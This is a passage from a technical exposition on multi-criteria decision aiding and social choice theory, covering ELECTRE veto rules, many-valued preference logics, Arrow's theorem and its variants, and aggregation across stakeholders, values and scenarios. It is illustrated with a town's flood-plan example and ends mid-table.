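ELECTRE I has a concordance test, which checks whether the supporting sources have enough weight, and a discordance test. For the discordance test, the analyst gives each source a veto threshold, and x can't outrank y if any source puts y ahead of x by more than its threshold. This test ignores the weights, so even a source with very little weight can block a conclusion. The analyst can also set a smaller indifference threshold for each source. Bouyssou and colleagues distinguish four positions: x is ahead, behind by no more than the indifference threshold, behind by more than that but not by more than the veto threshold, or behind by more than the veto threshold. In the first two, the source supports the claim that x is at least as good as y. In the third it neither supports nor blocks the claim, and in the fourth it blocks it.

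For the flood plans, a conclusion passes the concordance test if a simple majority supports it, but any source that opposes it by 90 points or more blocks it.

| Majority result | Largest gap the other way | Survives the veto? |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100, source 2 | No |
| b over c | 90, source 3 | No |
| c over a | 100, source 1 | No |
| a over d | 60, source 2 | Yes |
| b over d | None | Yes |
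| d over c | 100, source 3 | No |

The cycles disappear because a, b and c are now incomparable with one another. The veto on a over b doesn't put b above a, since only source 2 supports that ranking. Plan d drops out because a and b both outrank it, leaving the client with a shortlist of a, b and c.

This calculation uses the size of the gaps within each row, but it doesn't need a shared unit. When the analyst added up the scores, tripling source 3's scores put c first. Here she would also triple that source's threshold, to 270, and the result would stay the same. She doesn't need exact gaps, as long as the client can say which ones are too large to accept. But the client still has to make a judgement across sources, because a gap is "too large" when no advantage on the other sources could make up for it.

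The result is the same for any threshold above 60 and up to 90. Between 90 and 100, the preference for b over c also remains, so c is no longer on the shortlist. Above 100, there are no vetoes and the cycles return. At 60 or below, only b's dominance over d remains.

### The case against a veto

The main drawback of the ELECTRE I rule is that the strength of a source's opposition makes no difference until it reaches the veto threshold, where that source alone blocks the claim. This is easy to see when the rule is written as a sum, as Bouyssou and colleagues do. A source adds its weight if it supports the claim, 0 if it opposes the claim without a veto, and −M if it has a veto, where M is too large for the other sources to make up. The claim holds if the sum reaches the concordance threshold. With the earlier weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, the claim that a is at least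 as good as b gets 0.65 from sources 1 and 3. If source 2 preferred b by anything from 1 to 89 points, it would add 0 and the claim would hold. At 90 points, it would add −M and the claim would fail.

A town can also impose a large loss in two steps when the veto would block it in one. Suppose source 2 gives three new plans, x, y and z, scores of 100, 50 and 0, while the other two sources slightly prefer y to x and z to y. Both preferences stand, because each step lowers source 2's score by only 50 points, too little to trigger the veto. The veto blocks only the direct claim that z is at least as good as x, so the town can still replace x with y, and later y with z, which lowers source 2's score by the full 100 points.

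A veto also fails to protect anyone when every alternative provokes a strong objection. Each flood plan leaves some source at least 90 points worse off than another plan would. If the client picks plan a from the shortlist, source 2 still suffers the loss that led it to object. A veto in the Security Council has a clearer effect, because blocking a resolution leaves existing policy in place. The flood plans have no such default unless the town can choose to do nothing, and then the veto favours whoever benefits from doing nothing.

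### Weakening support instead of cancelling it

ELECTRE III, which Roy published in 1978, removes the sudden jump. For each source, the analyst sets a preference threshold p below the veto threshold v. If the source puts y ahead of x by a gap g, its discordance index is

D = (g − p) ÷ (v − p)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In the version that Tsoukiàs and colleagues give, the credibility of "x is at least as good as y" is the concordance index multiplied by (1 − D) for each source whose objection exceeds a chosen cut-off.

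Suppose p is 40, v is 90 and the cut-off is low. Source 2 puts d ahead of a by 60 points, so D is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. The claim that a is at least as good as d has a concordance index of 0.65, which this objection reduces to 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. The reverse claim has an index of 0.35, which two objections of the same size reduce to 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13. Several moderate objections can therefore greatly weaken a claim, even though none would be a veto in ELECTRE I.

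For a over b, an objection of 89 points would leave a credibility of 0.013, and one of 90 points reduces it to zero. The last point no longer makes much difference, but a full objection still cancels any amount of support. The analyst also has to justify another threshold.

### Keeping reasons for and against apart

Tsoukiàs and colleagues object that both versions of ELECTRE discard information. In ELECTRE I, a claim fails if a majority supports it and one source vetoes it, and it also fails if nobody has much to say either way. They propose two separate relations, one recording sufficient reasons for "x is at least as good as y" and the other recording sufficient reasons against it. Each claim then has one of four values, in a logic that extends work by Nuel Belnap:

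| | No sufficient reasons against | Sufficient reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons for | True | Contradictory |
| No sufficient reasons for | Unknown | False |

*Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, gives an example in which five examiners compare five candidates, A to E, but some leave pairs unranked. One candidate is at least as good as another overall if at least three examiners say so and no more than one strictly prefers the other. This rule puts C above D, ties A with E, and leaves the other eight pairs incomparable.

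Two of those pairs are incomparable for different reasons. No examiner compared B with C, while two examiners prefer B to E and two prefer E to B. Tsoukiàs and Vincke record reasons for and against a claim separately, counting strict opposition from two examiners as a sufficient reason against it. The claims in both directions are unknown for B and C and false for B and E. The committee can make progress on B and C by asking someone to compare them. This won't settle B and E, because two examiners would still object to either claim even if the fifth took a side.

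The separate record also casts doubt on the one strict preference that the original rule produced. Two examiners prefer C to D, two consider them equal and one prefers D. Three examiners therefore accept that D is at least as good as C, and two object, so the claim is contradictory. Tsoukiàs and Vincke choose to treat this as a hesitation between ranking C higher and calling the two equal.

Suppose that, for the flood plans, a majority counts as sufficient reason for a claim and a 90-point gap as sufficient reason against it. The four majority results that the veto removed are then contradictory. The claim that c is at least as good as b is false, because only source 3 supports it and source 1 puts b 90 points ahead. But the claim that d is at least as good as b is unknown, even though every source ranks b higher, because no gap reaches 90 points. The analyst can avoid this odd result by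 also counting majority opposition as a reason against a claim. How sensible the four values are depends on these tests, which Tsoukiàs and colleagues leave the analyst and client to choose.

Support and opposition can also be matters of degree. For example, the claim that a is at least as good as b might have support of 0.65 and opposition of 1. ELECTRE III reduces the claim's credibility to zero, as if nobody had supported it. Tsoukiàs and colleagues measure contradiction by how far the sum of support and opposition exceeds 1, so they rate the claim 0.65 contradictory and 0.35 false. The analyst can therefore still see that a majority supported it.

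If the client needs a ranking, Öztürk and Tsoukiàs offer a score. A plan gains a point for each plan that it has sufficient reasons to match, and for each plan that has sufficient reasons against matching it. It loses a point in each reverse case. If only 90-point gaps count as reasons against, b scores 2, a scores 1, c scores −1 and d scores −2. Counting wins minus losses left a and b tied, but the objections separate them. However, this score gives an objection exactly as much weight as a majority, so an objection can no longer block a conclusion.

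Their other procedure makes one ranking from the reasons for and another from the reasons against, then keeps the comparisons on which both agree. It can't start here because the first ranking begins with the plans that no other plan has sufficient reasons to match, and the majority cycles leave no such plan.

### What discordance adds

*An axiomatic analysis of concordance-discordance relations* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2008) identifies the preferences that rules like ELECTRE I can represent. It starts with a client's preferences between whole alternatives and infers how she treats differences on each attribute. One difference is at least as large as another if replacing the other with it never overturns a conclusion that alternative x is at least as good as alternative y.

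Without vetoes, such rules distinguish only positive, zero and negative differences on an attribute. A lead of 1 point has the same effect as a lead of 100 if both exceed the indifference threshold. Vetoes split the negative differences into ordinary and "intolerable" ones, which requires changing only one axiom. Roughly, the original axiom is that no difference is worse than an ordinary negative one. Bouyssou and Pirlot restrict it to differences that the client accepts in at least one comparison. A difference that she never accepts, however large the advantages on other attributes, can then be a veto.

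Under the axioms, a veto is one-sided. Source 2's 100-point preference for b can block a over b, but it supports b over a no more than a small preference would. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention a possible "bonus" effect, in which a very large advantage counts for more, and suggest that several negative differences could together act as a veto.

An analyst can use the restricted axiom to look for a veto. She takes the loss that worries the client, makes everything else as favourable as possible, and asks whether the client would now accept it. If so, other gains can compensate for the loss, though they may have to be large. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the client would also refuse under an additive model if the loss outweighed all the available gains combined.

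Even when the rule has the ELECTRE form, the client's preferences may not determine the vetoes. If she rejects every conclusion that one attribute opposes, however slightly, the analyst can describe this as a veto or as a concordance test that always requires that attribute's support. The two descriptions of the Security Council differ in the same way. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that researchers could test the axioms on real preferences, but they had not yet begun to do so.

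### Seven values instead of four

A claim can also be true from one point of view and unsettled from another. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding in a new seven-valued logic* (Greco and Słowiński, 2024) illustrates this with a dean who compares five students by a weighted average of their grades. She considers three perspectives, the first of which gives mathematics, physics, literature and philosophy equal weights of 0.25. A moderate perspective gives the two sciences 0.3 each and the two humanities 0.2 each, and an extreme one gives the sciences 0.4 each and the humanities 0.1 each. Within each perspective, every weight can vary by up to 15%, as long as the weights sum to 1.

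In a given perspective, the claim that one student is at least as good as another is true if it holds for all these weights, false if it holds for none and unknown otherwise. Combining the three perspectives gives seven values:

| Overall value | Results in the three perspectives |
|---|---|
| True | True in all |
| Sometimes true | True in one or two, unknown in the rest |
| Unknown | Unknown in all |
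| Contradictory | True in one or two, false in the rest |
| Fully contradictory | True in one, false in one, unknown in one |
| Sometimes false | False in one or two, unknown in the rest |
| False | False in all |

Student 1 has grades of 80, 90, 50 and 70 in the four subjects, and student 2 has 70, 80, 80 and 70. With equal weights, student 2 leads by 75 to 72.5 and stays ahead when the weights vary. In the extreme perspective, student 1 leads by 80 to 75 and also stays ahead. In the moderate perspective, they tie at 75, and small changes in the weights can put either student ahead. The claim that student 2 is at least as good as student 1 is therefore fully contradictory. The dean can trace the contradiction to literature, where student 2 is 30 points ahead, and discuss how much that subject should count.

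The extra values help explain a disagreement more than they help resolve it. To rank the students, the dean gives a true claim 1 point and a sometimes true claim half a point, with matching deductions for false ones. Unknown, contradictory and fully contradictory claims all count as zero, so the distinctions between them don't affect the ranking. The students rank in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3.

Greco and Słowiński's reasons against a claim also differ from a veto. A perspective counts against a student if she loses under all its weights, even by a fraction of a point, and a disastrous grade in one subject gets no special treatment. Their ELECTRE-based variant uses only the concordance test, so a dean who wants a very poor grade in mathematics to block a conclusion would still have to add a veto.

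## Which properties a rule and its result can have together

For the fifth check, the analyst asks which properties the client requires of the rule and of the relation it produces. There may be no rule that satisfies all the requirements, even though each may be modest. Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result of this kind in 1951, showing that no method of combining orderings meets all of a short list of requirements, each of which most people would accept.

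### Arrow's conditions

Write x Pᵢ y if source i strictly prefers x to y, and let P be the strict part of the final relation R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: F returns a relation for every list of n weak orders on A.
- Ordering: R is always a weak order.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every source i, then x P y.
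- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every source orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the final relation does too. In symbols, if Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on {x, y} for every i, then F(R₁, …, Rₙ) and F(R′₁, …, R′ₙ) agree on {x, y}.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no source i such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of sources greater than one. Bouyssou and colleagues state it for three or more voters, but the minimum of three applies to the alternatives, and two voters are enough. With only two alternatives, simple majority meets every condition.

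Independence, the least obvious of the five properties, requires the combined order of two plans to depend only on how the sources order those two. Borda's rule violates it. Suppose source 2 changes its order of the flood plans from b, d, c, a to b, a, d, c. Every source still orders a and b as before, but a now gets 7 points and b gets 6, so a overtakes b. Majority satisfies independence because it compares each pair of plans separately.

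Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to combining two demands. The choice must not depend on preferences about unavailable alternatives, and it must follow a single preference relation that stays the same whatever is available. When the town drops plan d, Borda's rule can meet only one of these demands. If the analyst recalculates the points, b loses its lead, as before. If she keeps the original points, b still leads, but only because of where the sources ranked d, which the town can no longer choose.

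### Why a dictator appears

The proof by Bouyssou and colleagues uses decisive groups. A group of sources is decisive on (x, y) if x P y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other sources prefer.

If a group of sources can get x ranked above y when all its members want this and every other source wants the opposite, it can do the same for any other pair of alternatives.

1. Let every member of G rank x first, y second and z third. Let every other source put y above both x and z, and leave open how it orders x and z.
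2. G gets its way, so x P y. Every source ranks y above z, so weak Pareto gives y P z. By transitivity, x P z.
3. By independence, only the sources' orders of x and z matter to this result. Since the sources outside G could have ordered them in any way, G is decisive on (x, z).

A similar argument, with z at the top of G's ranking, makes G decisive on (z, y). Repeating the two moves covers every pair.

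The rest of the proof shows that a smallest decisive group has only one member. By weak Pareto, all the sources together are decisive, and because there are finitely many of them, there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose that for the flood plans it consists of sources 1 and 3, so neither is decisive alone. With d left out, source 1 ranks a, b, c; source 2 ranks b, c, a; and source 3 ranks c, a, b.

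1. Sources 1 and 3 both rank a above b, so a P b.
2. Only source 3 ranks c above b. If the result were c P b, source 3 would have won against all the others and would be decisive alone. So c is not strictly above b and, because R is complete, b is at least as good as c.
3. By transitivity, a P c. But only source 1 ranks a above c, so source 1 is decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption.

In a larger group, one member replaces source 1, the other members replace source 3, and everyone outside the group replaces source 2. The smallest decisive group therefore has one member, who is a dictator.

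### Asking less of the result

Since the last two steps rely on completeness and transitivity, an analyst might hope to avoid the dictator by relaxing one of them.

She could keep completeness and require transitivity only for strict preference. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that with this weaker requirement, a committee can split a long list into shorter ones, choose from each and then choose among the winners, and the result won't depend on how it split the list. Step 3 now fails, because a P b and a tie between b and c no longer imply a P c.

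But source 1 still has a veto. If the result were c P a, then a P b would give c P b, and source 3 would again be decisive alone. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, first circulated in 1969), Gibbard proved that every such rule is a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which one group of sources settles every pair its members agree on, and any pair they disagree on is a tie. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published the same result in 1972.

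Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with six sources, two with weights of 0.4 each and four with weights of 0.05 each. One alternative is strictly better than another if the sources that prefer it have more than 0.7 of the weight, and otherwise the two tie. The two large sources have 0.8 together, but without one of them the other five have only 0.6. One alternative is therefore strictly better exactly when both large sources prefer it, so the four small sources have no influence even though they hold a fifth of the weight.

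Suppose the two large sources rank the flood plans as sources 1 and 2 do, and the four small ones rank them as source 3 does.

| Claim | Weight in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b over d | 1.0 | b strictly better |
| b over c | 0.8 | b strictly better |
| d over c | 0.8 | d strictly better |
| a over b | 0.6 | Tie |
| a over d | 0.6 | Tie |
| c over a | 0.6 | Tie |

Plans a and b are unbeaten. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 0.55 to give the small sources some influence, the last three claims also succeed, and a, b and c form a cycle.

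A slightly stronger requirement is that ties arise only because small differences don't count, as for the coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar. Each alternative then has a position on a scale, and one is strictly better than another if it leads by more than a fixed amount, say 1. Such a relation is called a semiorder. The relation in the table isn't a semiorder, because b would have to lead d by more than 1 and d would have to lead c by more than 1. That would put b more than 2 ahead of c, so a couldn't be within 1 of both b and c. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, proved that Arrow's result still holds for semiorders when there are at least four alternatives, so this requirement again leads to a dictator.

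The analyst could instead require only that strict preferences never form a cycle, which guarantees at least one unbeaten alternative. Some rules without an oligarchy meet this requirement. Suppose five sources compare four alternatives, and x beats y only if at least four of them prefer it. A cycle would have at most four steps, each lacking the support of at most one source, so at least one source would support every step. This is impossible because each source's own preferences form a weak order. No source has a veto, since the other four can always outvote it.

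The drawback of the four-out-of-five rule is that every three-to-two split is a tie, and a tie can survive even if one source changes sides. A client may want a single change to break a tie, as May's positive responsiveness requires. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) restates Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's theorem that if a rule never produces a cycle and satisfies weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness, some source has a veto over every pair. Whenever that source strictly prefers x to y, x is at least as good as y in the result. Bouyssou and colleagues mention the veto without positive responsiveness, but the four-out-of-five rule shows that the theorem needs this condition.

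That rule also needs more sources than alternatives, but the flood case has three sources and four plans. If two sources are enough for a strict preference, the cycles return, and if all three are required, each has a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved that when alternatives outnumber sources, even a rule without positive responsiveness must let some source veto a certain number of pairs. An analyst with three criteria and dozens of alternatives can't avoid such vetoes by choosing a better threshold.

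### Leaving pairs unranked or giving degrees

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps full transitivity but drops completeness. In the flood profile, b and c may then be incomparable, so the analyst can no longer infer that b is at least as good as c from the fact that c is not strictly above b. The result is again an oligarchy, but when its members have opposite preferences about a pair, that pair is incomparable instead of tied.

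If the rule must also treat all sources alike, every source belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark then strengthens the Pareto condition. If every source ranks x at least as high as y, the result must too, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers x, the result must rank x strictly higher. Dominance is then the only rule left. Any rule that uses only orderings and meets these conditions must therefore let a single source block a conclusion, which had seemed to be a weakness of dominance in particular.

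Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking many pairs. The difference between ties and incomparability matters less when the client only wants a shortlist, because if no source has ties, an oligarchy leaves the same alternatives unbeaten whether its members' disagreements are treated as ties or as incomparability.

Instead of a yes or no for each pair, a rule can return a degree between 0 and 1, such as the share of sources that support the claim. For the flood plans, a over b, b over c and c over a each have a degree of 2/3. Let R(x, y) now stand for the degree to which x is at least as good as y. To obtain a transitive relation wherever the analyst sets the cut-off, the degrees must satisfy

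R(x, z) ≥ min(R(x, y), R(y, z))

The flood plans fail this test because a over c has a degree of only 1/3. According to Bouyssou and colleagues, rules that always pass it give the sources very unequal power, much as oligarchies and dictatorships do. A weaker condition is

R(x, z) ≥ R(x, y) + R(y, z) − 1

The shares always satisfy this condition, and here both sides equal 1/3. But it is too weak to exclude the cycle, so it doesn't help the analyst recommend a plan.

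### Inputs that are not rankings

These theorems assume that each source gives a weak order, but a source may leave pairs unranked, or may only group similar plans together. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) covers such cases by treating any relation as a graph, with an arrow from x to y for each pair (x, y) it contains. It considers rules that include every arrow that all the sources contain, leave out every arrow that none of them contains, and decide on each arrow solely from which sources contain it. The last requirement is a form of independence.

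A group of sources is winning if an arrow enters the result whenever exactly the members of that group include it. If the result must be transitive whenever the inputs are, the overlap of two winning groups must also be winning. Suppose one winning group includes (x, y), another includes (y, z), and only their overlap includes (x, z). The first two arrows enter the result, so transitivity requires the third. Majority rule among three sources fails this condition, because sources 1 and 2 form a winning group, as do sources 2 and 3, but source 2 alone does not.

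Repeatedly taking the overlap of winning groups leads to a smallest winning group, the oligarchy. If the result must also be complete, the oligarchy shrinks to one source. When all sources in a group include only the arrow (x, y) and all other sources include only (y, x), a complete result must include at least one of these arrows, so either the group or the remaining sources must be winning. Endriss and Grandi conclude that transitivity alone is enough for an oligarchy, even if the sources' own relations are incomplete, a case that Pini and colleagues had studied in 2009.

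Clusters raise the same difficulty. Suppose one department groups plans a and b together, another groups b and c, and a third groups all three. A majority puts a with b and b with c, but only one department puts a with c, so the majority result isn't a set of clusters. Other properties, such as symmetry, are easier to preserve. If every source's relation is symmetric, the majority result is too.

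Giving some sources priority can be a deliberate choice. Under the lexicographic rule, the most important source decides and less important ones only break its ties. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, study a generalisation in which some sources may have no priority over each other. In this generalisation, one alternative is at least as good as another if every source agrees, or if each source that doesn't agree ranks below one that strictly prefers the first alternative. The three prove that this is the only way of combining relations that satisfies certain natural conditions similar to Arrow's.

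Suppose safety has priority over cost and appearance, which have equal priority. If two plans are equally safe, and one is cheaper while the other looks better, they are incomparable. If one is safer, it is preferred regardless of cost and appearance. Sources with no other source above them therefore form an oligarchy, and a single source at the top is a dictator in Arrow's sense. A client who puts safety first may want this. But if the top source ranks the plans without ties, as source 1 does, the other sources have no effect on the result.

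### What each approach gives up

Each of the earlier approaches avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up a different part of it.

| Approach | What it gives up | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority and outranking | A weak order as the result | The client may need only a choice or a shortlist |
| Borda's and Kemeny's rules | Independence | Positions among other alternatives carry information |
| Adding scores | The restriction to orderings | The sizes of gaps matter if the sources can supply them |
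| Dominance | Completeness | No comparison relies on a disputed judgement |

The case for outranking is weaker if the client needs a full ranking. The exploitation step, which derives the ranking from the outranking relation, can again make the order of two alternatives depend on which others are included. Bouyssou and Pirlot link the irregular results of these methods to Arrow's theorem.

Adding scores lets the analyst compare two plans using only those plans' scores, so it satisfies a version of independence. Ranking by medians also satisfies it, and requires comparable levels but not meaningful gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the sources give grades such as "good" or "poor". If the number of sources is odd and at least three, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of orderings. If the sources' standards may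 differ widely, a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

Limiting the weights, as the town did when it capped each at one half, also uses more than the orderings. This is why the town could place a above d without giving up transitivity or letting source 2 block the conclusion.

A defender of majority could instead give up the unrestricted domain. If every source's preferences fit a common line, as in the left-to-right elections described earlier, majority among an odd number of sources gives a full weak order, not just a Condorcet winner. An even number may not give one, because ties can occur. For example, if one source ranks c, a, b and another ranks b, c, a, both fit the line b, c, a, but a ties with b and b ties with c while c beats a. Adding a "phantom" source with a fixed ranking that fits the line makes the number odd and restores the weak order.

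A client who wants only a choice could accept a similar restriction. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, add to May's three conditions a requirement that removing unchosen alternatives not change the choice. When there is a Condorcet winner and no source has ties, choosing that winner is the only rule that meets all four conditions. No rule meets them on domains more than slightly larger than this one. With strict rankings, this impossibility already arises for three sources and four alternatives, which is the size of the flood case.

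### Whether to insist on independence

Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about infeasible alternatives. Gerry Mackie replies that the condition also excludes information about feasible ones. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would make the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of how voters ranked Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot and preferences about him were just as observable.

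Fairness can also require such information. In an example by Mark Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. This division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check this, we have to know how Ann and Bob each rank the current division against the one in which they swap baskets. Independence forbids using that information to compare the current division with a third one.

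A more practical argument for independence is that rules without it give people an incentive to misreport their preferences. Under Borda's rule, plan b beats plan a by 6 points to 5. Source 3's true ranking is c, a, b, d. If it instead reports a, c, d, b, plan a wins by 6 points to 5, a result source 3 prefers.

Replacing Borda's rule won't remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule that chooses a single winner from rankings without using chance must have a dictator, allow only two possible winners, or sometimes reward a voter for an insincere ballot (encyclopedia article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*). The theorem doesn't determine how often these opportunities arise or how easily a voter could recognise them, so some rules may still be much harder to manipulate than others.

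### Whether aggregation is futile

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea. That year, L. Gargaillo drew a similar conclusion about decision aiding in a reply to an article on the Paris metro extensions. If no rule has all the properties a reasonable person would want, the recommendation may reflect the analyst's choice of rule more than the preferences she started from.

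Bouyssou and colleagues consider this too radical. The theorem shows that no rule is perfect, but a client can still have good reasons to prefer one imperfect rule to another, and she may not need every property.

The client's demands can be impossible to meet even if she has only one profile and doesn't need a rule for every possible profile. Suppose the town wants a weak order that puts b above d, as all the sources do, and wants the rule to treat every two-to-one split alike. No weak order meets both demands. If the majority prevails in these splits, a, b and c form a cycle, and if the minority prevails, they form the reverse cycle. If every such split is a tie, b ties with a and a ties with d, so b ties with d, although every source ranks b higher.

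Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved general impossibility theorems for single profiles in 1976. The theorems assume that a rule must treat two pairs of alternatives alike if each source's preferences over both pairs follow the same pattern. Paul Samuelson rejected this requirement because such pairs can differ in important ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his objection, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and Paul supports a transfer from Peter to himself while Peter opposes it. If their fortunes were reversed, they would take the same sides, but the transfer would go from poor to rich. Someone who judges the two transfers differently has a reason to reject the requirement, and with it the impossibility.

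Riker's worry still partly applies to the flood plans, because switching between Borda's and Kemeny's rules changes the recommendation. But Bouyssou and colleagues point out that the analyst, unlike someone running an election, can ask the client for an overall preference on some pairs. If the client can compare a and b directly, the analyst doesn't need a rule to settle that pair.

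## Whether stakeholders, values and scenarios pose the same problem

The impossibility theorems apply to any list of preference relations over the same alternatives, regardless of where the relations come from. Colorni and Tsoukiàs conclude that merging opinions, values or scenarios is technically the same problem. If simple majority produces a cycle when the rows of the flood table are stakeholders, it produces the same cycle when the rows are scenarios.

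Tsoukiàs extends the parallel to weights. One stakeholder's opinion may count more than another's, one attribute may be more important than another, and one scenario may be more likely than another. He expresses all three as statements that one dimension is "more important" than another. A client can also combine stakeholders, attributes and scenarios in a single statement, for example that two stakeholders like plan x on one attribute and dislike it on another, but only under a particular scenario.

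The parallel between stakeholders, values and scenarios lets an analyst apply one theorem to all three. It helps less in choosing a rule, because the reasons for wanting a property such as equal treatment depend on which of the three is being combined.

### Where the three differ

A town has a good reason to give each resident the same influence, but Bouyssou and colleagues reject equal treatment for values that differ in importance. Treating scenarios equally amounts to assuming they are equally likely, which evidence can contradict. The conference accepts Alice's paper in two of her three scenarios, and in both her first choice is to buy the ticket now. A simple majority rule across the scenarios therefore puts buying now first, even though the conference rejects most papers.

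The analyst also decides how many scenarios there are. Suppose the flood table's rows are scenarios, and she splits the fast rise into a daytime and a nighttime scenario with the same ranking. Under simple majority, c becomes the only unbeaten plan, although nothing about the river has changed. Weighting scenarios by probability prevents this, because the two new scenarios share the original's probability.

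Adding scores means something different in each setting. If plan b scores 100 on safety and 10 on looks, the client gets both the protection and the ugly wall, and can judge whether one makes up for the other. If the scores belong to two stakeholders, one person gains and another loses. If they belong to two scenarios, only one of them will come true, so nobody will experience the total. A good result in a scenario that never happens can't compensate anyone, so expected utility theory relies instead on axioms such as the sure-thing principle to justify adding across scenarios.

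A client can sometimes wait to see which scenario comes true, as Alice can by reserving a ticket. Waiting won't settle a conflict between cost and safety in the same way, though the client may change her mind about them.

People can misreport their preferences, as source 3 could under Borda's rule. The ranking under a scenario can also be distorted, because somebody has to supply it. An engineer who favours one plan may exaggerate how well it would perform in a fast flood, or how likely a fast flood is. The analyst therefore needs to know who supplied each relation, even when the sources are not people.

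Another difference, which Bouyssou and colleagues point out, is that social choice theory takes the voters' rankings as given, whereas an analyst builds the ranking under each value through a long modelling phase. That work may leave some pairs incomparable or make indifference intransitive. The analyst can also revise a ranking that she built badly, but she should not revise a stakeholder's vote.

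### What orderings allow when the sources are scenarios

Rankings under scenarios have more structure than rankings from separate people. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) treats a plan as a list of outcomes, one for each scenario. The client has a single ranking of outcomes for all scenarios, and one plan is better than another under a scenario if its outcome there ranks higher. A second relation records which of two sets of scenarios is more plausible.

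Fargier and Perny then require the comparison of two plans to depend only on which plan does better in which scenarios. This combines Arrow's independence condition with neutrality. They prove that these conditions leave only one kind of rule: plan x is at least as good as plan y if the set of scenarios in which x does at least as well as y is at least as plausible as the set in which y does at least as well as x. When plausibility is measured by probability, this is majority rule with scenarios weighted by their probabilities.

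The rule can therefore produce the same cycles. Fargier and Perny give an example with three equally likely scenarios that has the same pattern as the cycle among a, b and c. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule gives a complete ranking, but only because the first scenario outweighs the other two together.

Their theorems show that something like this must happen. Arrow's theorem holds the alternatives fixed and varies the profile, whereas here the client's ranking of outcomes is fixed and the rule must compare every plan, real or imaginary, that assigns outcomes to scenarios. If at least three outcomes differ in rank and strict preference must be transitive, one group of scenarios acts as an oligarchy. When no scenario is more likely than another, that group contains every scenario and the rule reduces to dominance.

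Requiring a full weak order leaves only a lexicographic rule, which takes the scenarios in order of plausibility. The first scenario must be more plausible than all the others together, so a client who considers two scenarios equally likely can't use the rule. Fargier and Perny also found that requiring only that strict preferences never form a cycle gives some scenario an absolute veto.

Alice's problem shows that these rules ignore the size of gains and losses. Under weighted majority, reserving a ticket beats not submitting only if acceptance is more likely than rejection, and it beats buying now only if rejection is more likely than acceptance. So no acceptance rate can make reserving the sole winner. Yet Colorni and Tsoukiàs expect her to reserve, because the fee is small and the reward is large.

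*Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003) adds postulates of unanimity and anonymity and shows that likelihood must then take the form of a "necessity measure". Under this measure, x beats y if the most plausible scenario in which x does better is more plausible than the most plausible one in which y does better. Less plausible scenarios can never combine to outweigh a more plausible one. If the plausibility of the three flood scenarios followed the order of their probabilities, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first would decide every comparison, although the other two are together more probable.

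One way to avoid this problem is to compare each plan with a target. Suppose those three numbers are probabilities and the town wants an outcome worth at least 50 points. Plan b reaches the target with probability 0.75, a with 0.65, d with 0.35 and c with 0.25. This method always gives a ranking, and it only requires knowing which outcomes meet the target. But if the town wants at least 95 points, a comes first with 0.40 and b second with 0.35, so the client would have to justify the target. Fargier and Perny propose rules of this kind as a subject for further work.

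Another approach judges a plan by its worst outcome but lets implausible scenarios count for less. The analyst gives each scenario a plausibility π from 0 to 1, takes the larger of 1 − π and the outcome's utility in each scenario, and scores the plan by the lowest result. Suppose π is 1 for scenario 1 and 0.5 for scenario 2. Plan f leads to the best of four outcomes in scenario 1 and the worst in scenario 2, while plan g leads to the second-best and the third-best. If the utilities from best to worst are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, f scores 0.4 and g scores 0.3. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, f scores 0.6 and g scores 0.7. The ranking of the plans reverses although the order of the outcomes is the same, so the client must compare how plausible a scenario is with how good an outcome is. This kind of commensurability does not arise among stakeholders.

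In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier survey such approaches and find that each has a defect. Some leave too many plans incomparable, some lead to overly risky choices because they focus on the most plausible scenarios, and some use a value scale too coarse to separate the plans.

### Merging stakeholders and values

When preferences vary by more than one kind of source, such as by stakeholder and by value, the analyst has to choose which kind to merge first, and the order can change the result. Suppose three stakeholders compare plans x and y on three values, and the analyst uses simple majority at each step.

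| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Majority of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | x | x | y | x |
| Stakeholder 2 | x | y | x | x |
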